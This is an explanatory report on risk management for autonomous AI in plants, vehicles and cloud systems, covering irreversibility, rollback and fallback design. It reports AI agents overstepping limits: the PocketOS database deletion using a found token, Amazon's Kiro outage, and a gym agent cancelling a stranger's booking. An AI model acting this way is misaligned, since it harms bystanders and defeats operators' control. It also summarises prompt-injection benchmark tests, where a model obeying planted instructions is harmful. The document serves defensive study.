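# Managing Extreme Risks from Autonomous AI in High-Stakes Operations

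## Autonomous AI in high-stakes operations and the basics of risk management

An autonomous AI system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Companies now run such systems in gas plants, on public roads and in the computer infrastructure that other businesses depend on. Some of these are high-stakes operations, in which a single failure can cause death, very large loss or lasting damage. Risk management is the older discipline of working out how an activity can go wrong, how likely and how bad that would be, and what would reduce the risk to a level that someone is prepared to accept. Its methods developed around machines whose behaviour engineers could largely specify in advance. Much of the difficulty with AI arises because engineers cannot specify its behaviour to the same extent.

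### An agent in a cloud account and a controller in a gas plant

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car-rental firms. An agent is an autonomous system, built on a general-purpose model, that can use tools to search files, run commands and log in to other services. This one was Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, it was working in a staging environment, a test copy of the software, when it ran into a problem with a credential. It chose deletion as the fix, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found an API token (a string of characters that gives access to another company's service) in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway, the cloud provider, a command that deleted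 the live product's storage. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Rental firms lost bookings, and some could not find the records of people who had arrived to collect a car. Railway later recovered the data.

The second case is a success, as far as anyone has reported. In October 2025 the Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2025) announced that several of its AI controllers were running acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. This process uses a solvent, usually an amine, to wash hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of raw natural gas. Yokogawa also calls the controllers agents, though they are quite different from Cursor. They learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and a formula written by engineers scores the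 results, and they now adjust the process directly. Yokogawa, which is the vendor, reported initial figures of 10% to 15% less amine and steam, around 5% less power and far fewer manual interventions, but its evaluation was still under way. Yokogawa (2023) had already described the same algorithm running a distillation column at an ENEOS Materials chemical plant for almost a year. Conventional controllers could not manage that job, and experienced staff had done it by adjusting valves by hand.

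At Fadhili, people chose the task and the equipment, and the AI chooses the settings. The Cursor agent had a small task and chose nearly everything else, including the diagnosis, the remedy and the key it used. If the gas controllers fail badly, Aramco loses production, and its workers are the people closest to the poisonous gas. In the Cursor case, the loss fell first on PocketOS, which had chosen to use the agent, and then on rental firms and travellers who had no part in that choice.

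### General and narrow systems, developers and operators

The Fadhili controllers and self-driving systems are narrow, meaning that engineers built each for one job and it can do no other. Narrow systems can still be unsafe. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) cites a recall by the robotaxi company Waymo, which a US regulator disclosed in December 2025, over software that could let its cars pass stopped school buses. But engineers can state that failure in one sentence, stage it on a test track and check whether the new software stops the car. A general-purpose agent can do whatever its tools and credentials allow, and nobody has a full list of those actions.

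Dai and colleagues propose six dimensions for measuring autonomy in operations: the scope of the system's actions, its authority to commit to them, their speed, the means of overriding them, how much they limit later options, and how tight the guardrails are. One system can therefore be more autonomous than another on some dimensions and less on others. The gas controllers arguably have more standing authority than anyone meant Cursor to have, since they act directly on the process all day, but their scope is one unit of one plant. Cursor's scope was far wider than its task, and nobody was going to override it in the nine seconds available.

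The developer trains the model, and the operator runs it in a plant, vehicle, clinic, company or armed force. At Fadhili, the developer is Yokogawa and the operator is Aramco, and both worked with the same plant. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic was the developer and PocketOS the operator, but two other firms were also involved. One had built the software that turns the model into an agent, and Railway had built the interface that accepted the command. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) observes that under existing standards, each organisation must work out whether it is a producer, provider or customer. General-purpose AI blurs these roles because some firms hold several at once and customers adapt models for new uses. The distinction between developer and operator is still useful because they know different things. Anthropic could not know that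 PocketOS's files contained a powerful token, and PocketOS was poorly placed to know how often the model improvises when a credential fails.

### Risk and its two definitions

In safety engineering, risk is the probability that harm occurs combined with the severity of that harm. Electropedia's *risk* (2013), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), takes this wording from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which the IEC and ISO publish for people who write safety standards. The definition doesn't specify how to combine the two, but they are usually multiplied. A one-in-ten chance of losing £10,000 then equals a one-in-100,000 chance of losing £100 million, since both give an expected loss of £1,000. But a company with £5 million in the bank would survive only the first loss. Dai and colleagues similarly object to judging autonomous systems by their expected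 performance, because in high-stakes settings rare cases can account for most of the harm.

ISO 31000 is the general standard for managing risk in organisations of any kind. Its accompanying vocabulary, ISO's *Risk Management* (2022), defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be positive, negative or both. On this definition, the steam that Fadhili might save and a possible gas leak are both part of the risk. Guide 51 instead treats the steam saving as a benefit, which whoever approves the system has to weigh openly against the risk.

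PocketOS is a harder case for Guide 51, because lost bookings plainly affect a company's objectives but may not be harm. The guide's 2014 definition of harm, which the drilling industry's glossary reproduces in IADC Lexicon's *Harm*, covers damage to property and the environment as well as harm to people, though writers often mention only people when they summarise the guide. Whether the lost bookings count therefore depends on whether a database is property and whether a day without it is damage.

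ISO 31000 has a weakness too, because objectives belong to somebody, normally the organisation managing the risk. A company can buy insurance to protect its objectives, but that still leaves the traveller at the rental desk without a car. Ziosi and colleagues take the structure of their process from ISO 31000 but give priority to Guide 51 for its content, and they leave out risk transfer because it does not itself reduce harm. That seems the right choice where the loss can fall on outsiders, as it did here. The two definitions are closer in practice than their wording suggests. According to a note to the ISO definition, in the version on the European Union Agency for Railways' *Risk* page, people often express risk as the consequences of an event combined with their likelihood.

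### Hazards, safeguards and layers

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm if conditions are unfavourable. At PocketOS, the hazard was the combination of a delete command that took effect immediately and a token with access to the whole account, stored on a disk where an agent could read it. That state could have lasted for years without hurting anyone. In a gas plant, a typical hazard is a low liquid level at the bottom of the tower where solvent meets gas. If the level drops far enough, high-pressure gas breaks through into equipment built for low pressure. Under the broader ISO definition, a hazard is any source of potential harm, so the hydrogen sulphide itself would count.

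A safeguard, which the standards call a control, lowers the probability or severity of harm. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by Mahmoud Abdelwahab for Railway, describes one safeguard of each kind. Railway already offered tokens that work only within one project or one of its environments, and a token limited to staging would have kept the agent out of the live system. Railway's web dashboard also delayed every deletion by 48 hours. Such a delay does not prevent a mistaken deletion, but it makes one nearly harmless. The agent had used the programming interface, where the delay did not apply.

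Inherent risk is the risk before any safeguards, and residual risk is what remains once they are in place. Suppose that 2 agents in 100 would delete something vital in a given year, and that a safeguard stops nine in ten of these deletions. The residual probability is then 2 in 1,000, but the deletions that still happen do as much harm as they would have without the safeguard.

Defence in depth means several independent layers of protection, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. If three layers each fail once in a hundred demands, and independently, they fail together once in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single cause disables all the layers. If that happens once in a thousand demands, the overall failure rate rises to roughly one in a thousand, and a fourth layer with the same weakness would barely reduce it.

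PocketOS had more safeguards than the headlines suggested. Its founder, Jer Crane, said that the project's configuration contained explicit safety rules, and the company kept staging separate from production and had backups. But the rules were instructions to the same model whose judgement failed, and prompts "are not enforceable constraints", as Dai and colleagues put it. The token gave access to both staging and production. The delete command then cascaded to the backups, which Crane believed were gone. According to Abdelwahab, they only looked unavailable in the interface, and Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of hardware failure or natural disaster. One token and one command therefore bypassed several protections that had looked separate, and the data survived because the command could not reach at least one copy.

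### The five steps

Ziosi and colleagues adapt the ISO 31000 process into five steps: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation.

Planning sets the scope and objectives of the exercise and the criteria for how much risk is acceptable. For Fadhili, the scope is easy to define because the AI controls one unit with known inputs and outputs. At PocketOS, the scope needed to cover everything the token could access, but a sensible planner would have limited it to the staging environment. Ziosi and colleagues treat finding the real boundary as an open problem. There is no standard way to list the dependencies of a system that several vendors have assembled, and blind spots appear where one company's product connects to another's.

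Identification is the search for sources of risk, the events they could lead to, the controls already in place and the consequences. Process engineers have established techniques for this and decades of accidents to learn from, but AI agents have only a short record. In December 2025, four months before the PocketOS deletion, a cost-management feature of Amazon's cloud went down. According to a Financial Times report relayed by Reuters, the interruption lasted 13 hours and began when engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, which it said can cause trouble with any developer tool, and denied the newspaper's report of a second outage. Whichever account is right, a careful operator would have listed both an agent that treats deletion as a repair and the permissions that allow it as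 sources of risk.

Risk analysis estimates the likelihood and severity of a failure. Yokogawa built a simulator of the plant, trained the controllers in it and assessed their reliability before connecting them to the real control system. It also had evidence from the ENEOS column, where the AI had coped with a swing of about 40°C in outdoor temperature and with modifications to the plant during a maintenance shutdown. This evidence, which again comes from the vendor, is decent for ordinary operation. It is thin for a failure that might come once in ten thousand years, and a simulator reproduces only the upsets that its builders thought of. It is hard to see how anyone could have estimated the chance that Cursor would go looking for a token, but anyone could have established the severity in an afternoon by checking what the token gave access to. Operators can assess severity even when they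 can only guess at likelihood.

Evaluation compares the result with the criteria from the planning step and ends in a decision to accept the risk or reduce it. Yokogawa introduced the Fadhili controllers in three phases, which at least gave Aramco natural stopping points. PocketOS may never have made such a decision. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right scope obvious, and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. Whoever created the token accepted the risk to the whole account, probably without knowing it.

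Mitigation reduces the risk until it meets the criteria. Yokogawa connected its controllers to the plant's control system in a way that kept the existing safety functions. In such a setup, a low-level trip, for example, can close its valve whatever the AI commands. Railway has extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the programming interface and now delays the deletion of backups as well. Amazon has made peer review mandatory for access to production. Ziosi and colleagues warn that many controls for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, are too new for anyone to know how well they work in practice. Delays and trips are a good place to start because they have been used for a long time and work the same way whether the command comes from a model, a script or an engineer.

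### Two traditions

All five steps require people who know both the system and the setting where it runs. For general-purpose AI, that knowledge is split between two traditions that developed separately. Developers of the most capable models publish policies for catastrophic risks, called frontier safety frameworks, which cover what a model could do in any setting, whoever uses it. Sector rules, such as those for power plants, road vehicles or medical devices, cover what a particular system does in a particular setting.

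Ziosi and colleagues criticize the developers' approach because it uses a model's abilities as a proxy for risk and is less systematic about how and where people deploy the model. The PocketOS case supports their criticism. Sending a delete command takes no dangerous ability, and a one-line script with the same token would have done the same damage, so a test of dangerous abilities would probably not have given warning. The weakness of the sector approach is that it relies on the task staying the same. An inspector can examine a controller for acid gas removal much more easily than a model that writes software for one customer and schedules maintenance for another, and that its developer may replace within months.

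Industrial autonomy is moving beyond single process units. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) reported in June on a product for the petrochemical company Borouge International. If control rooms also adopt general-purpose models, the people who understand the model will mostly work for different companies than the people who understand the plant.

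## Extreme and irreversible failures

Anyone assessing an autonomous system has to ask how large a loss each failure could cause and whether that loss could be reversed. An extreme risk is the possibility, however improbable, of harm so large that later successes would not make up for it. An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can undo in the time available, except at prohibitive cost. The two are easily confused because the worst cases, such as a nuclear war, are both extreme and irreversible. But PocketOS recovered its entire live database after losing it, while an agent in Australia took a quite minor action that it could not undo.

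### A place on a waiting list

An AI agent was booking gym classes for a man called Andrew. According to Android Authority, it found a flaw in the booking software that let it reserve classes months earlier than the gym intended. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether it could move him up. The agent found it could cancel other people's reservations and tested this on the person who was first on the list. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the agent telling Andrew that the cancellation "actually went through" and that he was now third.

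The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), Australia's cyber-security and signals intelligence agency, published a notice about the incident on 11 August 2026. According to the notice, Andrew had not explicitly approved the removal and the agent could not reverse it. ASD connects the incident with specification gaming, in which a system technically achieves an objective in a way that conflicts with what the user wanted.

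A lost place in a gym class is not an extreme risk, but the agent that cancelled the stranger's reservation could not restore it. Gym staff presumably could have, if told before the class began, but after the class nobody could. Whether an action is irreversible therefore depends on who is trying to reverse it and when. ASD advises people to keep agents to low-risk tasks and to have a person review their actions, particularly where other users may be involved. That seems right, since Andrew could accept risks only to his own bookings.

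### Harder cases

It is fairly easy to judge whether a deleted database can be recovered, because that depends on the backup. If there is a recent backup that someone has practised restoring, the loss is some hours of work and whatever customers entered after the backup was made. Otherwise the loss is permanent, even if the data was as minor as a sports club's fixture list. The command is the same in both cases, so it is not possible to tell from the command alone whether the data can be recovered.

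Publications on AI agents classify sent emails differently. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classes a sent email as compensable, meaning that nothing exactly reverses it but a further action, such as a correction, leads to an acceptable state. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action. They differ over what counts as the email's effect. Another email can correct a wrong delivery date, but it can't make a customer forget a rival's confidential prices. In high-stakes work it is safer to treat the message as irreversible, because an agent that has just sent the wrong thing is badly placed to judge how the reader took it.

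Published secrets vary in the same way. If an agent posts an access key on a public page, the owner can revoke the key, though somebody may already have used it. If the agent posts a patient's diagnosis, anyone who has read it will still know it after the page is deleted.

Whether a wrong drug dose can be reversed depends heavily on time. Naloxone reverses an opioid overdose if someone gives it within minutes, but it cannot undo brain damage from a lack of oxygen, and it can wear off before the opioid does. The overdose is therefore reversible only for a short time, and only where someone is monitoring the patient and has the antidote. Whether a fatal dose counts as extreme is also debatable, because the answer always depends on who is being considered. The hospital goes on treating other patients, and its managers might say that thousands of successes outweigh one death, but those successes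 do not compensate the patient who died.

A missile launch is the clearest irreversible act on the list. Controllers can redirect some cruise missiles in flight, but nobody can recall an intercontinental ballistic missile. An irreversible launch is not necessarily an extreme failure, since a missile that lands in an empty sea may do little damage beyond the loss of the missile itself. An action that looks reversible can also have irreversible effects. If an agent cuts a district's electricity and restores it an hour later, someone on a ventilator at home may have died in the meantime.

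### Why averages mislead

Suppose an agent saves a firm £100 per task but has a 1 in 10,000 chance per task of making an error that puts the firm out of business, at a cost of £500,000. The average loss is £50 per task, so each task looks worthwhile. If 10,000 firms each run one task, about one fails and the group still ends up roughly £500,000 ahead. But a single firm running 10,000 tasks will probably fail before it finishes, leaving no later savings to cover the loss.

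The calculation is short. If each task has a probability p of an irreversible error, and the tasks are independent, the chance of completing n tasks without one is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one error is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With an error rate of one in 10,000 per task, the chance of at least one error in 10,000 tasks is about 63%. It is about 10% for 1,000 tasks and 95% for 30,000. To hold it to 1% over 10,000 tasks, the firm would need an error rate of about one in a million per task, a hundred times lower. Whether a 1% risk is acceptable is a separate decision.

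The firm's expected profit over the 10,000 tasks is still positive, at about £316,000, because a firm that survives earns £1 million. An investor with shares in a thousand such firms might reasonably want them all to go ahead, but the owner of a single firm has a 63% chance of losing it. When a harm reaches everyone at once, there is no wider group to average over. Small irreversible errors do not raise this problem. If the error is removing a stranger from a waiting list, 10,000 tasks produce about one removal, and the number of removals measures the harm well enough.

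The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which is not true of copies of one model. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a flaw that makes it fail at every task, and otherwise makes no errors. The chance of at least one error in 10,000 tasks is only 1 in 10,000, but if the flaw is there, all 10,000 tasks fail. The expected number of errors is still one, as before. An operator who knows only the average error rate cannot tell whether to prepare for an occasional accident or for a very rare failure at every task.

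Real agents take irreversible actions often enough that even rare mistakes matter. Anthropic had its model Claude label a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent), and 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day takes eight irreversible actions a day. If it gets one in a thousand of those badly wrong, it has about a 95% chance of making at least one such mistake within a year. The 0.8% is a rough estimate because Claude did the labelling and some calls may have been tests. Nearly half of the sampled calls came from software engineering, and Anthropic warns that averages can obscure the riskier deployments.

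One way to avoid averaging is to judge a sequence of actions by its least reversible step. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard that scores each step from 0 to 1 by how well a known inverse would undo it, then gives the whole sequence the lowest score. Nineteen fully reversible steps and one irreversible step would average 0.95, but POLAR scores the sequence 0. The safeguard refuses any sequence that scores below 0.80. The people who set up the system choose the step scores, so the scores are not probabilities that recovery will succeed.

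### Grading actions by how far they can be reversed

Most schemes for grading agents' actions borrow from databases. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes an older idea, the saga, which splits a long transaction into small ones and pairs each with an operation that undoes its side effects. Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes on this basis. Idempotent actions, in their usage, leave the world unchanged, such as reading a file. Reversible actions can be undone exactly, compensable actions can't but have an acceptable remedy, and irreversible actions have no remedy at a tolerable cost.

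Zhai and colleagues then consider a user who changes the instructions halfway through a task. If the agent has already taken a compensable action that conflicts with the new instructions, some loss is unavoidable. If the conflicting action is irreversible, the new instructions can't be fully satisfied. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions. Once the agent has acted, a better model does not help, though different tools or a different order of work would have. A better model may still avoid the wrong action, but the proof does not address this.

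Other schemes grade reversibility differently. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which covers agents that operate on-screen software, has three grades and counts a cancellation message as compensation for a mistaken notification. *L3M* (2026) adds a useful grade called agent-reversible, for actions where the software around the agent can restore the agent's own state, although the action may already have had an external effect.

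*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, November 2026) presents the most detailed scheme. It has five classes, each with a suggested rule for what the agent may do on its own.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a complete record of the earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a bounded cost | Ask, or use a budget agreed in advance |
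| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No recall or compensation is possible | Never act autonomously |

An action qualifies for R1 only if a full record of the prior state exists, the agent already has the authority to restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. The gym agent's action did not meet the authority condition, because the agent could cancel a reservation but not restore one. On these criteria, the action looks like R3 until the class begins and R4 afterwards. The PocketOS deletion was arguably R3 as well, since Railway had a copy, but a cautious classifier would have called it R4 because nobody at PocketOS knew the copy existed.

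Undoing an agent's action can destroy changes made after it. In one set of experiments, Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, made another edit as a second writer, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This erased the second writer's work every time. A program that merged the versions removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when both had changed the same line. In a database test, they deleted a table that the agent had created, which also deleted a row added to it later. The database then matched its original state, so a check against that state would have reported complete success.

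The grade can also depend on software that nobody considered when assigning it. In the Chromium and Firefox set-ups tested, reopening a closed browser tab restored an unsaved draft in a plain text box, but in Safari it did not. An unsaved draft in a rich-text editor was lost in all three, so any single label for "close tab" will be wrong in some cases. Grades can also change over time. Railway now delays deletions by 48 hours, so a deletion made on Monday can be reversed that day but may be final by Thursday.

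### Testing the classes on recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They put 333 of the tools in R0 and 115 in R4. They produced these draft grades with AI assistance, and the check on them was weak. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches, and gave 148 ratings. Of these, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher, meaning more cautious, and six were lower. Some differences came from assumptions about what outsiders might observe, as in the dispute over the sent email.

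The protocol has its own labels, which a tool's maker can use to mark it as, for example, read-only or destructive. Converting these labels into R0 to R4 gave a different class for 118 of the 481 tools that could be compared. For 61 tools, the difference changed whether the agent would have to ask permission. No label indicates that a remedy exists at a known price, so the conversion never produced an R2.

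The main test used 2,158 recorded runs from two public benchmarks, all with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In 949 runs, benchmark makers had planted hostile instructions in the material the agent read. The other 1,209 runs were benign. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could trace the result to a particular action in 29 of these. Their session guard, a program that considers what the agent has already read, would have paused for approval before that action in all 29. A simpler rule that requires approval for every write but no reads would have paused in 18.

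All 11 extra cases depend on how the guard treats the web. A request to fetch a page can carry private data to whoever runs the server, even though it looks like reading. Once the agent has read any data, the guard therefore grades any call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. When Waghmare and Sufi counted web visits as ordinary reading instead, the figure fell back to 18. This is good evidence that a rule based on reads and writes misses one way data can leak irreversibly, but weaker evidence for the five classes themselves.

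The extra protection added few interruptions. In the benign runs, the guard would have requested approval 1,904 times, about half a percent more than the simpler rule's 1,895. Both figures are high, at about 1.6 requests per run, and only 119 of the 770 benign runs that had originally succeeded would have finished under the guard without a request. Waghmare and Sufi had hoped their approach would reduce the number of approvals, but they report that it did not.

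The researchers acknowledge several limits. The 29 runs are a selected subset, and they warn against reading the result as a general 100% prevention rate. Replaying a recording cannot show what the agent or the user would have done after a pause. The test covers one model, does not measure harm prevented, and relies on the researchers' own judgement to map benchmark tools to classes. The classifier passed all 738 checks of its rules, but the expected answers came from those same rules. The sample is also small. A guard that misses one attack in ten would still stop 29 in a row about 5% of the time.

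### Rollback and the outside world

Rollback means returning a system to an earlier state after something has gone wrong. *GoEX* (2024) was an early proposal to let a model act first and then let the user check and undo the result, with limits on the damage the model could do. L3M can undo changes to files because it saves the old contents before each write. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) describes STRATUS, a group of agents that repair cloud services and can return a service to a safe state if a repair fails. On two benchmarks, STRATUS succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents. Rollback suits cloud repair because most of what matters is configuration that the operator controls.

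Saving a copy is not always possible. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, point out that nobody can make a private copy of a live production system for each agent and merge the copies later. In their design, each write first registers a compensating operation that would undo it, such as reapplying the previous configuration. This works only if the compensating operation is correct. An earlier system called SagaLLM relied on the language model to find that operation, and *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* warns that the model may invent one. Other agents may also have built on the change in the meantime, which is why *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls compensation under concurrency hard.

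A more cautious design holds back the effects of an agent's actions until they have been checked. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) has the agent edit a shadow copy of its files and holds outgoing messages and requests in an outbox. The system then checks the whole task before releasing anything, so it can detect when a harmless-looking summary contains a password from a log the agent read earlier. In 45 risky workflows, an agent without protection completed the harmful action every time, versions of existing defences stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. Chen and colleagues built those workflows around the kind of risk Cordon addresses, so the result is better evidence that the mechanism works as intended than of how often it would help in practice.

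None of these designs reverses an effect that has reached the outside world. A rollback can restore saved values only where the system is allowed to write, which excludes a reader's memory, another bank's ledger and a patient's bloodstream. Chen and colleagues concede that "the runtime cannot physically undo the external world after release". Their outbox usefully delays that release, but many tasks cannot wait until the end. Lyu and colleagues observe that an agent repairing a live system has to see the result of one change before it can choose the next. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that run continuously and found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of those works.

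Restoring the agent can even make matters worse. If its memory goes back to before a payment, it may pay again. A lost confirmation has a similar effect, which *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested by having agents carry out business tasks such as renewing a subscription. In half of the runs, the remote service completed the action but its reply never arrived. The agents finished 84% of the tasks when nothing went wrong. They recovered correctly from the lost reply in 47% of the tasks they could do normally. Agents that retried the action duplicated its effect in 53% of trials.

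A well-known remedy is to attach a unique key to each request so that the service can recognise a repeat. Recovery was perfect where the service supported such keys, but most of the tested services didn't, so the overall improvement was not statistically clear. The main study used two small open models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, so its exact percentages are weak evidence of how current leading agents perform, but Sah and colleagues found the same gap between ability and recovery in commercial models. Support for the keys also has to be added by whoever runs the payment service, who may not know the agent exists.

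### The case for caution and the cost of waiting

Rollback cannot undo effects on the outside world, so irreversible mistakes there can only be prevented before the agent acts. Delaying an action is worthwhile when someone may learn something relevant in the meantime. Suppose an agent proposes to delete an old storage volume that costs £20 a month, and there is a 1% chance that the volume holds data worth £50,000. Deleting it immediately carries an expected loss of £500. If the deletion is delayed by 48 hours, and someone notices 90% of such mistakes in that time, the expected loss falls to £50, in exchange for about £1.30 in extra storage fees.

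More generally, a delay is worthwhile if p × q × L is greater than the loss from waiting, where p is the chance that the action is wrong, q is the chance that someone discovers the mistake in time, and L is the loss if the action is wrong. If nobody checks the action during the delay, q is zero and the delay achieves nothing, no matter who is responsible for approval. If L is extreme, the formula understates the case for waiting, for the same reasons that averages are misleading.

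Delay and inaction can be irreversible too. A patient in anaphylactic shock needs adrenaline within minutes, and a doctor who waits for more information may lose the patient. The grading schemes handle this badly because they compare the world after an action with the world before it, so doing nothing always gets the best grade, even while the patient is getting worse. It would be fairer to compare the outcome with what would have happened otherwise, but that is much harder to establish. Waghmare and Sufi say that their classes do not replace an assessment of severity or field-specific limits, and this problem supports their caveat.

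Caution can also measurably reduce performance in less dramatic work. Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. The average task-completion score rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four of the weaker models did better on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. But one of the stronger models fell from 0.46 to 0.21 in retail, where much depends on doing what the customer asks. The score does not directly measure how much harm the refusals prevented, so these results don't settle whether the caution was justified.

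The objection defeats a blanket rule against irreversible actions, but caution is still justified wherever waiting does little harm, as in the cases of Andrew and PocketOS. The difficult decisions are those in which acting and waiting could both do irreversible harm. A warship's crew who fire on an approaching aircraft may bring down an airliner, but if they hold fire they may lose the ship. A rule that favours inaction does not help them. Preparation can help by making one of the options less final. A hospital that keeps naloxone beside the bed has more time to correct a wrong opioid dose, and a gas plant that can hold its feed for an hour has more time to find out why a level is falling.

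## Safe states and fallback when an operation cannot simply stop

A gas plant can sometimes hold its feed for an hour, but many operations cannot pause like this. An operational constraint is a limit that the operation cannot relax. Five kinds of constraint make it dangerous or useless for an autonomous system to stop and wait for help.

| Constraint | Example | Why stopping and waiting fails |
|---|---|---|
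| Deadline shorter than human reaction | Someone falls into a car's path less than a second before impact | Nobody can take over in time |
| Continuous service | A ventilator breathes for a patient | The patient survives only minutes without it |
| Physical limits | An aeroplane needs forward speed to stay up | It cannot halt in mid-air |
| Lost communication | A remotely driven car loses its radio link | The person who should help is at the other end of the link |
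| One chance only | A spacecraft fires its engine to enter orbit around a planet | It flies past while it waits |

Several of these can apply at once, and some are less absolute than they look. Japan's Akatsuki probe failed to enter orbit around Venus in 2010 and got a second chance in 2015 only because it had survived five years orbiting the sun.

### What counts as a safe state

A safe state is one the system can stay in without causing harm. A coding agent paused between two edits is normally in a safe state, because the files don't change and someone can review them days later.

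An aeroplane in flight cannot simply be switched off. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the nearest equivalent as flying in a safe circle, but the circle is safe only until fuel runs low. A nuclear reactor can be shut down, but the radioactive material in its core keeps producing heat. A reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power still makes roughly 200 just after shutdown and around 15 a day later. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down as designed after the earthquake, but the tsunami then flooded the generators that powered their cooling, and three cores melted. A ventilated patient has the least time of all. If the ventilator fails, a nurse can keep the patient breathing by squeezing a bag, but somebody has to keep squeezing it.

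A description of a safe state is therefore incomplete unless it includes how long the state lasts and what it depends on, such as fuel, cooling water or a nurse. These needs are easy to forget with cars, because a parked car seems to need nothing. In July 2026, idling Waymo robotaxis ran out of battery in holiday gridlock in San Francisco and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, 2026).

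Car industry standards disagree about what "safe state" means. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) defines it as a state in which a system "does not pose an unreasonable risk", which allows for some acceptable risk. It distinguishes this from a minimal risk condition, the state to which a self-driving system brings a car when it cannot finish a trip, because a car in that condition may still be in too much danger, for example if it has stopped in the fast lane of a motorway. One draft ISO standard treated safe state and minimal risk condition as the same.

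### Stopping or carrying on

A fail-safe system stops operating after a fault and enters a safe state. For example, a lift that loses power clamps its brakes, leaving passengers to wait inside. A fail-operational system keeps working after a fault, often in a reduced form, at least until it can reach a safe state. One taxonomy uses "fail-operational" only for systems that keep their full performance and "fail-degraded" for those that continue with reduced performance, but many engineers call both "fail-operational".

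*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) explains that if a driver supervises a car's automation all the time, the automation can shut off when it fails, because the driver is the backup. Without that driver, the car has to keep steering and braking after a failure, which requires duplicate steering, brakes, sensors and control software. The same car may need both designs within a minute, since it has to keep working until it reaches the hard shoulder, where it can stop.

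Fallback is difficult in remote driving because a lost connection removes both the driver and the backup. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) therefore bases the conditions in which such a vehicle may operate on what it can do by itself once the connection fails.

### How runtime assurance works

In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona. Hobbs and colleagues describe how his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Then the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

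This is an example of runtime assurance, in which a simple, verified program supervises a controller that nobody has been able to verify. The main controller was a human in this case, but the same arrangement works for a neural network. It runs as a loop, many times a second:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts where that command would take the system and whether the backup could still rescue it from there.
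3. If it could, the monitor lets the command through.
4. If not, the backup takes over and heads for a safe state.
5. The backup returns control when some condition holds, such as a clear flight path or a reset by a person.

Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, but they can retrain the main controller without repeating that work. The backup can also be much less capable than the controller it replaces. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which applies the scheme to machines that use large general-purpose models, calls this asymmetry fundamental. The F-16's backup can perform only one manoeuvre and doesn't need to be able to navigate, land or complete the mission.

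The version with a hard switch between two controllers is called the Simplex architecture. Other versions change the proposed command as little as possible to make it safe, which avoids sudden jolts but takes more computing. Hobbs and colleagues add that none of these versions makes it acceptable to install a main controller that nobody has any confidence in.

### The latest moment to switch

Suppose an AI is driving a delivery van at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary lorry, and the backup can do nothing except brake. It slows the van by 5 metres per second every second. Stopping from speed v with deceleration a takes v²/(2a), which here is 400/10, or 40 metres. The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take another 0.3 seconds to bite, so the van may travel for 0.4 seconds at full speed before it starts to slow. The distance it needs is:

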